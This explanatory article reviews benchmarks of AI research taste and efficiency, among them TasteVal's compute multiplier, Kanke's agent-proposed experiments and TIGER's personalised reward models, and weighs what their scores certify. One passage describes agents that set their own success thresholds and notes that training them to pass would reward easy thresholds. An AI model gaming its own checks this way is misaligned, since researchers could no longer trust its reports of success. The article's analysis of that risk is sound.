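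Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure, the *compute multiplier*, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

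Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best expert attempts, but the advantage could be small. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multiplier varies greatly between them. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and they are more confident in this trend than in any one model's figure.

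The models' final scores, measured against the expert's, have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. These two trends are compatible because scores usually rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose a score grows with the logarithm of computing time. A model that is twice as efficient will match the expert's 40-hour score after 20 hours, but after 40 hours it will be only about 19% ahead. The three-month figure therefore tracks reductions in computing time, so the slower trend is more relevant to somebody who wants better results.

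The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. The models also relied on familiar methods. A language model examined 540 of their official submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, so this finding reflects the tasks more than the difference between models and people.

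Four of the tasks also had a version that withheld the scoring method, so the model had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, drops of this size could be due to chance, and the experts still had the scoring method, so the comparison with them is unfair to the models. But much real research also has no given scoring method, and the results suggest that a good part of the models' success depends on having a clear target.

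### Whether this is taste

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they leave out significant parts of taste, "such as picking problems worth solving", which may improve more slowly. Kanke likewise points out that TasteVal and similar benchmarks all supply the problem. The name "TasteVal" can still be read more broadly. Hall and Myers present TasteVal's trend as being about AI's ability to "self-direct research", although in the main test the models had both a goal and a measure of success from the start.

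In a reply to readers of the post by Baig and colleagues, a member of the TASTE team distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and says it is uncertain how well the first will carry over to the second. Results from the two benchmarks hint that it may not carry over well. Opus 5 slightly outperformed the expert baseline on the four TasteVal tasks with clear scoring, but scored 51% on TASTE. TASTE is too small and noisy for this to settle much, but it isn't safe to assume that a model that can run an efficient series of experiments can also tell which series is worth starting.

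### Agents that choose their own experiments

Kanke's study gave the agents more freedom. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing as inspiration for new research. Working alone or as a team of copies, a model proposed five small experiments for each paper, set a threshold that each result had to pass, and estimated the chance of passing. It then ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate agents tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, and three language models audited the results.

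Based on the auditors' reviews and a literature search, 194 of the 415 experiments were judged sound, valuable and new. The agents were better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' reading and searching also seems to have added little to their judgement, since their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five descriptions.

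The study also shows why an experiment's success can be a poor way to score the proposal for it. The agents set their own thresholds for success, so training them to pass would teach them to set easy ones. Four of the agents tested whether a model's own mistakes harm its output more than random mistakes do, and reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three of these agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set strict statistical thresholds and passed only 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Yet the two GPT models proposed two-thirds of the experiments that the reviewers considered both non-obvious and more than a check of the original paper.

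Kanke's standard is only partly experimental. The experiment shows what happened, but language models rated the result's research value from 0 to 3, and their opinions may have the same biases as the agents'. A few human specialists could usefully check these ratings by grading a sample of the 415, and Kanke has published the data needed to do this.

### Learning one person's taste

If experts disagree because they want different things, a developer could try to learn what one researcher wants instead of looking for a common standard. *TIGER* does this with ratings of 2,000 research ideas, written in response to 400 requests that people submitted to a research website. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated all the ideas. *TIGER* then trained a separate reward model on each rater's preferences and used its scores to train a small model to write ideas for that rater.

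The table shows how often a reward model correctly ordered two ideas for each PhD researcher.

| Trained on the ratings of | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The reward models did only two to five points better when they learned from the researcher they were tested on than when they learned from the other one, so most of what they learned must be common to both. The difference between people and language models was much larger, which is a reason to check a language model before using it in place of a human judge. The two researchers may be unusually alike, though, and a larger group might have varied more.

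The evidence that the ideas improved is weaker. The two researchers preferred the personalised model's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. Only the language-model raters compared ideas trained on their own taste with ideas trained on someone else's. But *TIGER* includes a safeguard that Scientific Thinker's tournament lacked. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, and the training penalises ideas that present expected outcomes as established results.

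*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* needs far less from each person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms made 15 comparisons each. A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everybody. The system then estimates how much each researcher cares about each criterion, and in its simplest form predicts a choice between A and B from

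U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where x is A's score minus B's on a criterion and w is the weight the researcher gives it. If U is positive, the researcher should prefer A. Suppose A is two points ahead on novelty and two points behind on generality, and they are equal otherwise. Someone with weights of 0.6 for novelty and 0.3 for generality gets U = 0.6 and chooses A. Someone with the weights reversed gets −0.6 and chooses B. The full system adds rules for preferences that fixed weights can't express.

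Fifteen comparisons are too few to learn six weights and a set of rules from scratch, so the system starts from a community's average preferences and adjusts them. It learns that average partly from evidence that appeared after the proposals, which can include reviews, follow-up work and citations. Attention therefore influences the starting point, and it will most affect the rankings for researchers who have given the least feedback. The system still correctly captured cases in which researchers had opposite preferences between the same two proposals. In a trial, its personal rankings also brought up more of the proposals that users went on to inspect, refine or pursue.

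Personal models might help spread AI agents across a field, but they don't solve the problem of judging what is worth studying. If a researcher likes elegant but useless questions, their personal model would keep suggesting them.

### What a high score can certify

The tests differ in who picks the problem and what determines the score. A high score is good evidence only about the part of the task the model controls.

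| Test | Who picks the problem | What a high score certifies |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | People and Opus 4.6, in advance | The model can predict the firm preferences of a few researchers |
| SnyderBench | The model | Graders prefer its design, or its question, to a leading scholar's |
| Mule and colleagues | The makers of the benchmark | The model can predict which method will score higher |
| TasteVal | The designers of the test | The model reaches a set goal with less computing |
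| Kanke | The agent, starting from a paper | Other models find the agent's experiments sound, valuable and new |
| *TIGER* | The person making the request | One rater will like the ideas |

None of these scores would change if another team were about to publish the same result. A researcher in TASTE might mark a proposal down because the work already exists, but cannot know what other groups have only recently started. An experiment's result also doesn't depend on whether another team is running the same experiment.

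TasteVal's multiplier measures speed, but it doesn't measure a laboratory's lead over its rivals, who can use the same model. Suppose a laboratory would solve a problem in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18, and the work consists entirely of experiments. If both become 2.3 times as fast, they will finish in about 5.2 and 7.8 months. The model brings the result forward by nearly seven months, but the laboratory's own contribution, the time by which it beats its rival, shrinks from six months to about 2.6.

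Kanke comes closest to asking what others would do. Each of the six models read the original paper and listed ten obvious follow-up experiments, and 44% of the agents' proposals were on one of the lists. For one paper, about a faster way of generating text, the four larger models all put the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team. Proposals like these may be sound and valuable, but any laboratory with access to a similar model is likely to think of them. Because the lists come from AI models, they are at best a rough guide to what people would do, and they can't show how long anyone would take. Expert graders could estimate this by recording, next to each score, the date by which they expect somebody else to have the result, and their estimates could be checked against later papers.
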